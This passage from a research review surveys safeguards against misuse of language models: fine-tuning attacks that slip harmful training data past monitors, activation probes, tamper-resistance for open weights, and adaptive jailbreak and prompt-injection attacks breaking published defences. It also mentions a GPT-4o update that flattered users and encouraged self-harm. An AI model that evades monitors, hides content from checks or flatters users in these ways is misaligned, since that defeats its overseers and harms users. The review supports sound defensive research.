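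The researchers tested the idea on GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, using harmful multiple-choice questions. The training data passed OpenAI's screening. On one set of questions, models fine-tuned with either version of the attack answered 98.4% correctly. The researchers then added two monitors of their own, one for breaches of OpenAI's rules and one for anything suspicious. Accuracy was still 96.7% and 82.0% with the new attacks, compared with 16.4% and 34.4% with the two older attacks from 2024.

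Picking one of four options takes two bits of information, while a page of instructions holds thousands. Davies and colleagues sketch a way to extend the attack to free text, but they did not test it and expect that it might make the model less capable. They do not consider their attack the most practical one. Their result is strong evidence about a kind of check, but much weaker evidence about how much real help an attacker would get.

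### Can a company escape the argument?

A company could reject the first assumption and ban harmful text from training data. Davies and colleagues tried this. The attack became less reliable on some questions, but its accuracy was still between 69% and 97% with both monitors running. Banning harmful text in later conversations as well would give more protection, but it would also block moderators and translators who have to handle such text.

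The second assumption can also be disputed. A company might reword a model's answers before the customer sees them, which would remove information carried by the wording but not information carried by the content. Rewording would also interfere with what many customers pay for fine-tuning to control.

The most direct reply is to examine many items together, which the argument does not rule out because it concerns only checks of single items. Davies and colleagues give reasons to think this would be hard. Training sets can be very large, an attacker can pad them with unrelated material, and GPT-4o mini could still learn the pattern when the researchers spread it more thinly. They did not build a detector that looks across items and try to beat it, so it is still unclear how well one would work. It would also have to allow harmless patterns, because fine-tuning is meant to teach a model patterns.

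Halawi and colleagues suggested another defense, having the fine-tuned model check its own answers, since a model that has learned to read disguised text can judge its content. Their fine-tuned GPT-4 flagged 99.2% of its own harmful answers, while the original model flagged 4.2% of them. However, the attacker who fine-tunes the model could also train it to refuse or fail these checks.

### Reading the model's internal activity

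A probe avoids asking the model anything. Like the simple classifier that Ri and colleagues used to predict refusals, it works from the model's internal activity, which it turns into one score:

score = w · h + b

Here h is that activity as a list of numbers, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The company blocks text whose score is too high. Because the company runs the model on its own computers, it can read h even when it cannot understand the text.

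Sel, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Trojan-Speak* that a fine-tuned model can get past text classifiers while keeping most of its ability. Their defensive result is more encouraging. They trained probes on ordinary text, some about dangerous biology and some harmless, then tested them on disguised text, which was absent from the training data.

A probe's AUC is the probability that it scores a random harmful example higher than a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the original models, which could not understand the disguised text, the probes did worse than chance, with AUCs between 0.27 and 0.46. On the fine-tuned models, the AUCs were between 0.97 and 0.99. Once a model had learned to understand the content, its internal activity resembled that produced by openly harmful text.

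Text that is meaningless to one model can therefore be dangerous to another. Unlike a text filter, a probe can tell the two cases apart. Sel and colleagues also tried several ways of training a model to evade the probes, but none made a meaningful difference.

An earlier benchmark supports the same conclusion. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) reports that probes predicted harm accurately even for kinds of disguise they had not been trained on. Sel and colleagues are more cautious about that result, saying it depends on knowing the family of disguise in advance. The benchmark did not include attackers who adapt to the probes.

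Sel and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which attackers manipulated a model's internal activity so that probes went from catching 100% of harmful cases to catching none. A probe with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a probe catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Out of a million requests, it would flag 95 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones.

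The attacks by Davies and colleagues may also be harder for probes to detect than those Sel and colleagues studied. These attacks use requests in which harmful text can appear for legitimate reasons, so a probe that responds to harmful subject matter would also respond to a moderator's requests. The probe would need to detect that the model is working out a harmful answer, which is a finer distinction than the one in these tests.

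### OpenAI's withdrawal

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform, in three steps that OpenAI's *Deprecations* sets out:

- From 7 May 2026, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model could not start.
- From 2 July 2026, organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days could not train another.
- From 6 January 2027, the remaining active customers will not be able to create new training jobs.

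Customers can keep using the models they have already fine-tuned until OpenAI retires the base models. According to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, the mini versions of both, and all fine-tuned versions of these models on 14 January 2027. A customer who fine-tunes one of them on the last permitted day will be able to use it for about a week.

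OpenAI gave developers commercial and technical reasons for ending self-serve fine-tuning: newer models follow instructions and formats much better, prompting has become cheaper and faster, and fewer uses now require fine-tuning (email quoted in Sawers, 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*). The quoted passage does not mention safety or misuse. The closure removes a route of attack on OpenAI's models, but it is not evidence that the company judged fine-tuning impossible to secure.

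### What companies still offer

Microsoft still lets customers fine-tune some of OpenAI's models. In February 2026, davevoutila announced on the company's Foundry blog, in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (2026), that current customers could keep training those two models. In April, Microsoft (2026) extended a reinforcement learning service for OpenAI's o4-mini, a small reasoning model, to more than 13 of its cloud regions. Both announcements came before OpenAI's wind-down notice.

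Sawers reports that, as of May 2026, Google still let businesses fine-tune Gemini models through its Vertex AI service, and Amazon let customers fine-tune Anthropic's Claude through Bedrock.

These services normally don't give customers the model's weights. On Microsoft's pay-per-use deployments, for example, a customer cannot download the fine-tuned model, and Microsoft reserves it for that customer's use. The company can therefore keep filtering answers and can shut the model down, which it could not do once someone had a copy. Even so, Stanford HAI wrote in its policy brief that fine-tuning APIs bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones.

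Halawi and colleagues proposed a compromise in 2024 for models far more capable than anything openly available. Companies would let only trusted partners fine-tune these models and would monitor how the partners use them. Companies now do something close to this, possibly for a mix of reasons. Sel and colleagues note that companies do not yet offer unrestricted fine-tuning of the most capable models, and the OpenAI models that Microsoft's customers can still fine-tune date from 2024 and 2025.

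## Can safeguards survive when the weights are public?

Nobody has shown a safeguard that reliably withstands a determined attacker who has downloaded the model. Researchers have tried training models to resist later fine-tuning, but most of these defences failed when other people tested them. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data has held up much better, at least for specialised scientific knowledge. OpenAI has also tried judging a release as if its safeguards did not exist.

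### What the publisher gives up

A company that runs a model on its own computers can filter answers, close accounts and withdraw the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains why none of this works once people have the weights. Anyone running the model can switch off a filter that came with it. The publisher doesn't see the conversations, so it cannot spot misuse, and there is no account to close.

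The publisher also can't recall the model. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored an earlier version. It can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models it released that August. People download gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month.

Public weights include only the safeguards trained into them, and fine-tuning removes those cheaply. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. Modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

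Open models are also catching up. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the UK AI Security Institute put them four to seven months behind the leading closed models in 2026, compared with six to ten months at the start of 2025. British and American government testers found that the safeguards of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking tasks. For the hardest attacks, its limited skill was a better protection than its safeguards. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that it failed all 41 tests that involved running code through flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, while the strongest comparison models passed 20 on average.

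### Training a model to resist fine-tuning

The best-known attempt at a lasting safeguard is TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, built by rehearsing the attack during training. TAR fine-tunes a copy of the model on dangerous material for 64 steps and measures how much dangerous ability the copy has regained. It then adjusts the original so that the next copy will regain less. In simplified form, the training minimises

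λ₁ × E[ L_danger(θ + Δ) ] + λ₂ × L_useful(θ)

Here θ stands for the weights, Δ for the change that a simulated attack makes to them, and E for the average over many attacks. L_danger is high when the attacked model has recovered the dangerous ability, L_useful is high when the original model has lost ordinary ability, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two. Δ depends on θ, but calculating exactly how would mean working back through every step of the attack, so TAR treats Δ as fixed and applies the gradient from the attacked copy directly to the original.

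The choice of L_danger mattered a great deal. TAR trains the attacked copy to be uncertain, spreading its probability evenly over many tokens, and this eventually held for the whole simulated attack. When the researchers tried the more obvious approach of making the attacker's loss as high as possible, the loss rose sharply for the first few steps and then fell again, so an attacker only had to keep going.

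The researchers tested the method on Llama-3-8B with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on expert knowledge that is related to weapons but not itself hazardous. Random guessing would get 25% of the questions right. The researchers ran up to 26 different fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long.

| Subject | WMDP score without any defence | After attack, best earlier method | After attack, TAR | General knowledge, without defence → with TAR |
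|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 61.3% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 44.3% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 41.3% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

TAR kept most of the dangerous knowledge out of reach, but general knowledge fell by 10.6 percentage points on average, a large sacrifice for a developer whose rivals publish undefended models. It was also much less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time on the TAR model and 72.5% on the ordinary one. Tamirisa and colleagues found that some learning rates and some forms of fine-tuning that use less compute got past the defense.

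### What happened when other people tested it

In December 2024 Xiangyu Qi, who had led the 2023 study of fine-tuning attacks, and nine colleagues re-examined TAR and a method called RepNoise in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, and warned against relying too heavily on such methods in their current state. They repeated the attacks with different random seeds and made small changes to the training software, learning-rate schedule, prompt format or data. According to *A Few Steps Further* (2026), these changes overturned the original conclusions. The changes take little ingenuity, and an attacker whose first attempt failed would probably try several anyway.

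RepNoise trains a model so that its internal representations of harmful material look like random noise. An appendix to the RepNoise paper, *Representation Noising* (2024), had already reported that, at one learning rate, the defence survived three passes through the attacker's data with one random seed but failed after a single pass with another.

Casper and colleagues see the same pattern across the field. Researchers who propose a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but even the best defences last only several hundred steps when other teams test them.

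A fairer comparison needs the same attacks on every model, with settings tuned for each. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) ran nine attacks on 21 open models, five of which had extra defences, and searched 40 combinations of settings for each pairing of model and attack. It counted only attacks that left the model with at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, because a model that agrees to everything is little use to an attacker if it has lost the relevant knowledge. Every model reached at least 0.74 on StrongREJECT, the 0-to-1 scale of harmful usefulness, under its worst attack. TAR lowered Llama-3-8B's highest StrongREJECT score by 0.12, but the TAR model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model.

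The defences did better against a weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. After Hossain and colleagues tuned its settings, a defence called Booster cut one attacked model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07, but another's only from 0.56 to 0.41. Tamper-resistant training may therefore be useful against small amounts of bad data in an otherwise harmless dataset. Against the full-strength version of the same attack, no defence in this experiment kept the harmfulness score below 0.82.

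Attackers may not need to fine-tune. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested TAR and SEAM against two known attacks that involve no further training, one aimed at the refusal direction and the other at the opening of the answer. SEAM tries to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general ability. On Llama-3.1-8B, the more effective attack raised the success rate against SEAM from at most 2% to between 73% and 96%, depending on the test set.

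TAR resisted better, with attack success rates of 26% and 62% on two of the test sets. On the third, HarmBench, the paper gives both 33% and 77% for what appears to be the same experiment, so its TAR figures call for some caution. They also make the attack look somewhat stronger than it is, because a request counted as broken if any of 96 variants of the attack worked on it.

Kuo and colleagues then trained models against this attack too. Combined with TAR, the extra training lowered the success rate of fine-tuning from 77% on the undefended model to 43%, and that of the attack on the refusal direction from 99% to 67%. They think the models remain vulnerable because the knowledge is still in the weights, where a defence can hide it without removing it.

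### Leaving the knowledge out

An attacker can't extract knowledge that a model never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by removing biology relevant to weapons from the training data and training models from scratch on the rest. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens, so the experiment was far more expensive than adding a defence to a finished model.

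The filter had to use little enough computation to run on hundreds of millions of documents. A simple program first searched each document for terms from a blocklist, and about 91% were kept without further checks. In one version of the filter, the researchers discarded everything the search flagged. In another, they used a small classifier on part of the data to keep harmless documents that contained the listed terms. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

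The filtered models scored close to chance on WMDP's biology questions when they judged each answer without seeing the alternatives, and their scores on other subjects did not drop. The models still substantially resisted learning the missing biology when the researchers fine-tuned them on it for 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. Existing defences applied after training had lasted less than a tenth as long. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly broke one of those defences but had no effect on the filtered models' knowledge of dangerous biology.

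An attack of that size took about 17 hours on two GPUs, so the need for computing power would not stop many people. O'Brien and colleagues think the need for data might. WMDP and its accompanying material cost over $200,000 to produce, and a truly dangerous collection would take rarer expertise. The forum post *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* points out that attackers can also use AI models to help with the engineering, in which case a safeguard mainly raises their costs.

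The models in this experiment were deliberately modest, and weaker than other open models of their size. The tests were multiple-choice, and better attacks may exist. The experiment is good evidence that filtering can outlast the alternatives, but it doesn't show how a leading model with the same gaps would behave.

### When filtering is not enough

A model can use a fact it never learned in training if the prompt contains it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract with each question. Adding circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal activity when it processes harmful material, prevented this. But no combination of defences stopped an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the text.

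How much this matters depends on the task. If the answer is in a single passage, someone who can find the passage can read it without the model. The model could help more in a long project, where the hard part is choosing and combining many sources. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of whether a large model is worse at such work when it lacks knowledge of the subject.

Filtering training data also seems to work better for keeping out facts than for preventing behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues ran fine-tuning attacks on another team's models, which had been trained on data without toxic text, and found them no more consistently resistant than models trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that precise technical knowledge comes from a small set of documents, whereas a model can learn to be abusive or to comply with harmful requests without any particular document.

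The thoroughness of the filtering probably matters too, because a model can still learn a lot about a subject when only part of the text on it is removed. OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's training data for hazardous biology and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. With refusals removed from both, the two models performed about equally well on biology.

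Hacking is harder to filter out of training data than biology, because much of it is ordinary programming put to a different use. Moonshot tried to filter it out of Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026. It removed hacking material from the later stages of pretraining and from reinforcement learning but kept general programming, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. On Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the filtered model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the filtering, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

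Filtering therefore lowered the model's score by 9.5 percentage points, or about a tenth of the unfiltered version's score, but the published model still outperformed the one it replaced. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the lost skill an outsider could restore by fine-tuning on hacking exercises, which are easier to find than data on dangerous biology.

### Judging a release without its safeguards

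A publisher that expects others to remove a model's safeguards can remove them first and test what the model can then do. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) addresses whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to the company's "High" level of danger in biology, chemistry or hacking, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. In biology, High means that the model can give a novice meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat.

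Wallace and colleagues imagined a skilled attacker who had millions of dollars for computing but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals to nearly zero. For biology, they also trained it on specialist datasets and on using a web browser. For hacking, they trained it on 264 practice challenges.

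The fine-tuned biology model scored below OpenAI's closed model o3 on every internal test but one, where it scored a point higher. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 and scored three to five points higher than a version of the open model DeepSeek R1 with browsing. Training on hacking tasks made little difference, and neither gpt-oss nor o3 could break into any of the simulated networks without hints. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in any of these areas, and the company released it.

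Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open models, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what was already available. But their training data was limited and their tools were simple, so a better-equipped attacker might get more out of the model. Such an attacker can also return to the same weights years later with better methods.

Comparing a release only with existing open models carries another risk, which the paper acknowledges. If each new model is slightly more dangerous than the last, every release can pass while the total danger keeps rising. A developer therefore also needs an absolute limit. Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Despite the word "absolute", this is a comparative standard, because the frontier keeps moving.

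Few developers report this kind of testing. Casper and colleagues know of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer reported testing it with fine-tuning attacks before release. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no evidence in public documents that the main open-weight developers rigorously test their models with the safeguards removed.

### The case for publishing weights

The arguments for open weights don't depend on the safeguards holding. Much of what researchers know about why safeguards fail comes from models whose weights they could examine, including the work on the refusal direction and on the first few words of an answer. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek R1, whose release let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the frontier. Open weights also spread control over AI beyond a few companies.

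Open models give users privacy and independence. A hospital can run one without sending patients' records to anyone, and a business can keep using a version it has fine-tuned for as long as it likes. OpenAI's customers, by contrast, will lose their fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o in January 2027. Moonshot argues that open models also help defenders, since more organisations can use them to check their own software, including neglected old systems.

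If a model adds little to the dangerous abilities people can already get, withholding its weights would mostly inconvenience honest users. The case for withholding them is stronger when the model is well ahead of any open one, because publishing the weights would give everyone its most dangerous abilities at once.

Casper and colleagues suggest releasing such models in stages, first to a limited group or through a service the developer controls, and publishing the weights only later. The developer could then watch for unexpected misuse and change its plans before the weights are public.

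## Can a model be made immune to jailbreaks?

Probably no method published so far can make a model immune to jailbreaks. Researchers keep proposing defences that cut attack success to almost nothing in their own tests, but other researchers then break most of them with attacks designed for the specific defence. Theorists have also argued that some weakness will always remain, although their proofs rest on assumptions that real products only partly meet.

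### Defences that stopped nearly every test attack

The easiest defence to add is a safety prompt, which is text that the developer adds to every conversation. Some safety prompts protect against planted instructions. Spotlighting uses special tokens to mark which text the model should trust, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after any outside text so that the model doesn't lose track of it. To defend against jailbreaks, robust prompt optimization (RPO) runs a gradient search much like GCG's, but looks for a string that makes the model refuse known attacks.

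A developer can also train the model on known attacks. This often works well against those attacks and poorly against others. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, compared an ordinary version of the open model Mistral-7B with one trained to resist GCG suffixes and one protected by their own method, circuit breaking. (Andy Zou also led the 2023 paper that introduced GCG.)

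| Attack success, in % | Ordinary refusal training | Trained against GCG | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 |
| PAIR, in which another model rewrites the prompt | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 |
| TAP, transferred | 85.8 | 68.7 | 17.5 |
| Harmful opening prefilled | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 |
| Average of ten tests | 76.7 | 31.7 | 9.8 |

Circuit breaking is aimed at the harmful answer instead of the attack. It uses two collections of text, one harmful (x_h) and one ordinary (x_o). Training changes the model's internal activity on the harmful text and leaves its activity on ordinary text alone. With h for the new model's activity and h₀ for the original's, the loss is

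L = a × max(0, cos(h(x_h), h₀(x_h))) + b × ‖h(x_o) − h₀(x_o)‖

The cosine is 1 when the two patterns of activity point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. Training starts with all the weight on the first term and gradually shifts it until a and b are equal. If the method works, the model breaks down or refuses when it begins a harmful answer, whatever the prompt.

On Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers reduced the average attack success rate from 38.1% to 3.8%, and a version with further controls, called Cygnet, reduced it to 0.8%. Scores for general ability barely changed, but refusals of ordinary requests rose from 2.2% to 6.2%.

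These tests were tougher than most, since several of the attacks used the model's weights. But the attacks weren't designed to beat circuit breakers specifically, and Zou and colleagues had tuned the method on a fixed set of attacks from the same benchmark, HarmBench. About a month later, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) made a few simple changes to one kind of attack and reached 100% success. The original paper had reported 9.6% for it on Llama-3 and 15.7% on Mistral. This kind of attack feeds the model lists of numbers that correspond to no real words, so nobody could carry it out through a chat window.

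### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Ordinary text can defeat circuit breakers too. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested twelve defences against adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed with knowledge of the defence. The attacks broke circuit breakers on 100% of HarmBench requests and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the other eleven defences.

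All their attacks, which came from four kinds of attacker, followed the same loop: propose some texts, score how well each one works, and use the best to write the next batch.

- A gradient search, GCG, which they used only against RPO.
- A language model with no safety training, which learned by reinforcement learning to write attacks. It received the methods section of the paper on each defence, and for each task it had 32 sessions of five attempts.
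- An evolutionary search, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote promising earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per task.
- More than 500 people, in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

Against RPO, the reinforcement learning attacker succeeded 98% of the time and GCG succeeded 96% of the time. The reinforcement learning attacker also succeeded in every case it tried against StruQ, which trains a model to ignore instructions in outside data. MetaSecAlign, a later defence of the same type, had let through only 2% of a fixed set of attacks, but the evolutionary search succeeded against it 96% of the time. Data Sentinel checks for planted instructions by testing whether a model can still repeat a secret word after reading the text. The attacker got past it and made the model do a different task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as an undefended model.

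The fullest results are for AgentDojo, a test in which an AI agent does simulated office and travel tasks while an attacker plants instructions in what the agent reads. The table compares AgentDojo's fixed attack with the evolutionary search. Protect AI, PIGuard, PromptGuard and Model Armor are separate detectors, and MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request to see whether it takes the same actions.

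| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack → search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack → search | Ordinary tasks Gemini completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% → 90% | 0% → 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% → 94% | 0% → 75% | 72% |
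| Model Armor | 28% → 90% | 0% → 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% → 89% | 0% → 71% | 58% |

PIGuard resisted attacks best on Gemini, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it, so some of its resistance may come from blocking too much. GPT-5 Mini was harder to attack under every defence. Nasr and colleagues expect a bigger budget would break it too, but did not try one.

People, as a group, were the strongest attackers. On the 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both people and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded on 69%. Three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. Most submissions failed. Against MELON, for example, no more than 2.4% succeeded on any model. The 100% success rate therefore describes what hundreds of people can do between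 them, which fairly represents the public a chatbot faces but not any one user.

The researchers tested only two of the twelve defences, RPO and circuit breakers, against jailbreaks in the sense used here. They tested the other ten against planted instructions. They also left out designs that fix an agent's plan before it reads outside text, because most of the attacks could not have worked against those designs. The study is therefore very strong evidence against the defences it covers and somewhat weaker evidence about defences in general.

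### Why a fixed test flatters a defence

Let s(t) be the chance that an attack t succeeds. A fixed test with a list T of attacks measures an average, while an attacker who can keep trying is interested in the best attack among all those possible, A:

fixed test: (1/|T|) × Σ s(t), over t in T

determined attacker: max s(a), over a in A

The average can be close to zero while the maximum is close to one, and an attacker has to find only one way through. This partly explains Xu and colleagues' observation that defence research lags behind attack research.

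The average can be misleading. The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so a defence that did nothing would have got a perfect score on that model. Publicly listed attacks are usually ones that worked on earlier models. Developers have had time to train against them, and the designers of a defence may have used them as examples.

The choice of attacks also matters. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) tested 19 published attacks on six models. On GPT-4o, three well-known role-play prompts never worked, while the best attack that disguised the request worked on 98% of the harmful goals. The disguised attacks had 36 attempts and the role-play prompts had 5, but that explains little of the gap, because plain requests succeeded about equally often with either number of attempts (8% and 7%).

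Luo and Han then combined defences at different stages, such as a filter on requests and another on answers, and found that some combinations gave substantial protection with little loss of usefulness. They tested these against existing single-message attacks, with a limited number of tries. Their result is therefore a reasonable guide to how a product would fare against people who copy jailbreaks from the internet, but not against someone who studies the product.

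Automatic judges can also make a defence look stronger than it is. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that a defence whose filter resembles the judge can score almost perfectly, because the two miss the same harmful answers. A judge can also make an attack look more successful than it is. In one experiment by Nasr and colleagues, the attacking model learned to raise its score by repeating a string many times, which proved nothing about the defence. The researchers therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand.

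Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much computation that would take. Security researchers usually assume that attackers have plenty of computing power too. A defence can still be secure under this assumption if breaking it would take too much computation, as with encryption, but Nasr and colleagues do not think a defence qualifies if it can be broken with a few days of work on ordinary GPUs.

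A company may still have reason to use such a defence. When the search succeeded against Gemini, it typically needed 13 queries with no defence and 46 with PIGuard, and someone who sends dozens of suspicious requests to a live service may lose their account before an attack works. The search also received each detector's confidence score, which a service need not reveal. Nasr and colleagues call detectors limited but useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

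### The record with images

Researchers had already met many of the same difficulties with images. An adversarial image contains changes too small to notice that make a classifier mislabel it. This problem is much more clearly defined than jailbreaking. In a standard version, the attacker may change each pixel by at most 8 levels out of 255, and the attack succeeds if the label is wrong. Yet Rando and colleagues describe even this "toy" problem as largely unsolved after a decade of work. Variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defences published at leading conferences.

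One approach did bring real progress, which was to train the model on the worst attack available at each step instead of on a fixed collection. In symbols, the training solves

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, x for an image, y for its correct label, and δ for a change to the image no larger than ε. The inner part finds the most damaging change, and the outer part trains the model to withstand it. This protects the model only against the kind of attack used in training.

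Doing the same for text is hard. A jailbreak can be any text, so there is no natural counterpart to ε. The inner search is also much weaker, and a developer can't train against the worst attacks without finding them. A gradient method that takes little compute finds better attacks on images than any person could, but people still find better text attacks than programs do. Nasr and colleagues call gradient attacks on text "still unreliable", because a small change in wording can have a large, unpredictable effect. Rando and colleagues describe such searches as close to random, which fits the finding by Hofer and colleagues that GCG did no worse when it chose its swaps at random.

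Programs may catch up at breaking defences. In *AutoAdvExBench* (March 2025), an AI agent broke 75% of the image defences it received in a simplified form, but only 13% when it had to work through the original code. Coding agents have become much better since then. *AutoAdvExBench* also notes that jailbreak research is young compared with the decade and hundreds of papers spent on images, so its failures so far are weaker evidence that no solution exists.

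### Proofs that some weakness must remain

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that a prompt can bring out any bad behaviour that training has made rare but not removed. They treat the model's text as a mixture of a badly behaved source P₋ and a well-behaved one P₊:

P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

Safety training makes α very small, but a prompt shifts the balance. After a prompt s, the odds that the text comes from the bad source are

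α / (1 − α) × P₋(s) / P₊(s)

Suppose each sentence typical of the bad source multiplies these odds by e^β on average. After n sentences the factor is e^(βn), which eventually outweighs any α above zero. Wolf and colleagues prove that a prompt of

(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences is enough, where behaviour has a score from −1 to 1 and ε is how close the model's score must come to the bad source's. If α is one in a billion, β is 5 and ε is 0.1, that is about five sentences. Making the bad source a thousand times rarer adds only 1.4 more. A safety prompt adds to the length required, roughly in proportion to its own length, but does not prevent the attack. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, the default safety prompt delayed the change by about one sentence.

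The proof depends heavily on the assumption that the bad source stays distinct from the good one however long the prompt is, and that it behaves badly after any prompt. A model may have a small chance of producing a harmful sentence without containing such a source. The proof also builds its prompt from the bad source, which a real attacker cannot access directly. The experiments used a model fine-tuned to behave badly as a stand-in for that source, and they tested attitudes such as anti-immigration views rather than dangerous instructions.

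The theorem covers only the model's next sentence, not the product built around the model. A product can have filters around the model and a limit on the length of prompts. Wolf and colleagues say such a limit might, in theory, protect a well-trained model. A model that never learned the relevant chemistry could behave as badly as the theorem predicts and still be of no use to an attacker.

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue that filters that judge text by its meaning cannot be perfect either. Their first argument concerns programs, which models can read and write. By Rice's theorem (1953), no general procedure can decide from a program's description whether the program will behave in a given way. The researchers acknowledge that the theorem assumes computers with unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to real ones.

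Their second argument does cover texts of limited length. It assumes that a model can put its answer into any reversible code the user describes, and that the user can decode it. For any harmless text and any forbidden text of limited length, some code turns the forbidden one into the harmless one. A filter that checks only the answer therefore cannot distinguish a harmless text from an encoded forbidden one, and it would have to block everything to block every encoded forbidden text.

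This rules out a perfect filter on answers alone, but it does not show how many real attacks a filter would catch. Most products also screen the request, where the user would have to describe the code. The models of 2023 often made mistakes when told to answer in code, and a company can refuse such instructions, though this would also turn away some honest users. Glukhov and colleagues did not consider monitors that read a model's internal activity.

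Glukhov and colleagues also describe users who ask for the harmless parts of a harmful whole in separate conversations and then combine them. A filter that checks one conversation at a time cannot detect this, much as checks on single training examples failed to detect the fine-tuning attacks of Davies and colleagues. But the user has to know how the parts fit together. For example, a user could in principle get a model that only names letters of the alphabet to spell out anything, but would have to know the text already. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat misuse as a security problem and rely more on controlling access and monitoring users.

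A later proof relies on the fact that filters are usually much smaller than the models they protect. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) use time-lock puzzles, which are messages that nobody can read without a set amount of computation. They construct a model that can open such a puzzle and follow the harmful instruction inside, while any filter that runs much faster than the model cannot distinguish the prompt from a harmless one. The proof shows that such models exist, but not that any commercial model is one, and the researchers concede that theirs may be contrived. It also assumes that the filter has no access to the model's internals, so it does not apply to the internal monitors that OpenAI uses with GPT-6 Astra.

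### Is full robustness out of reach?

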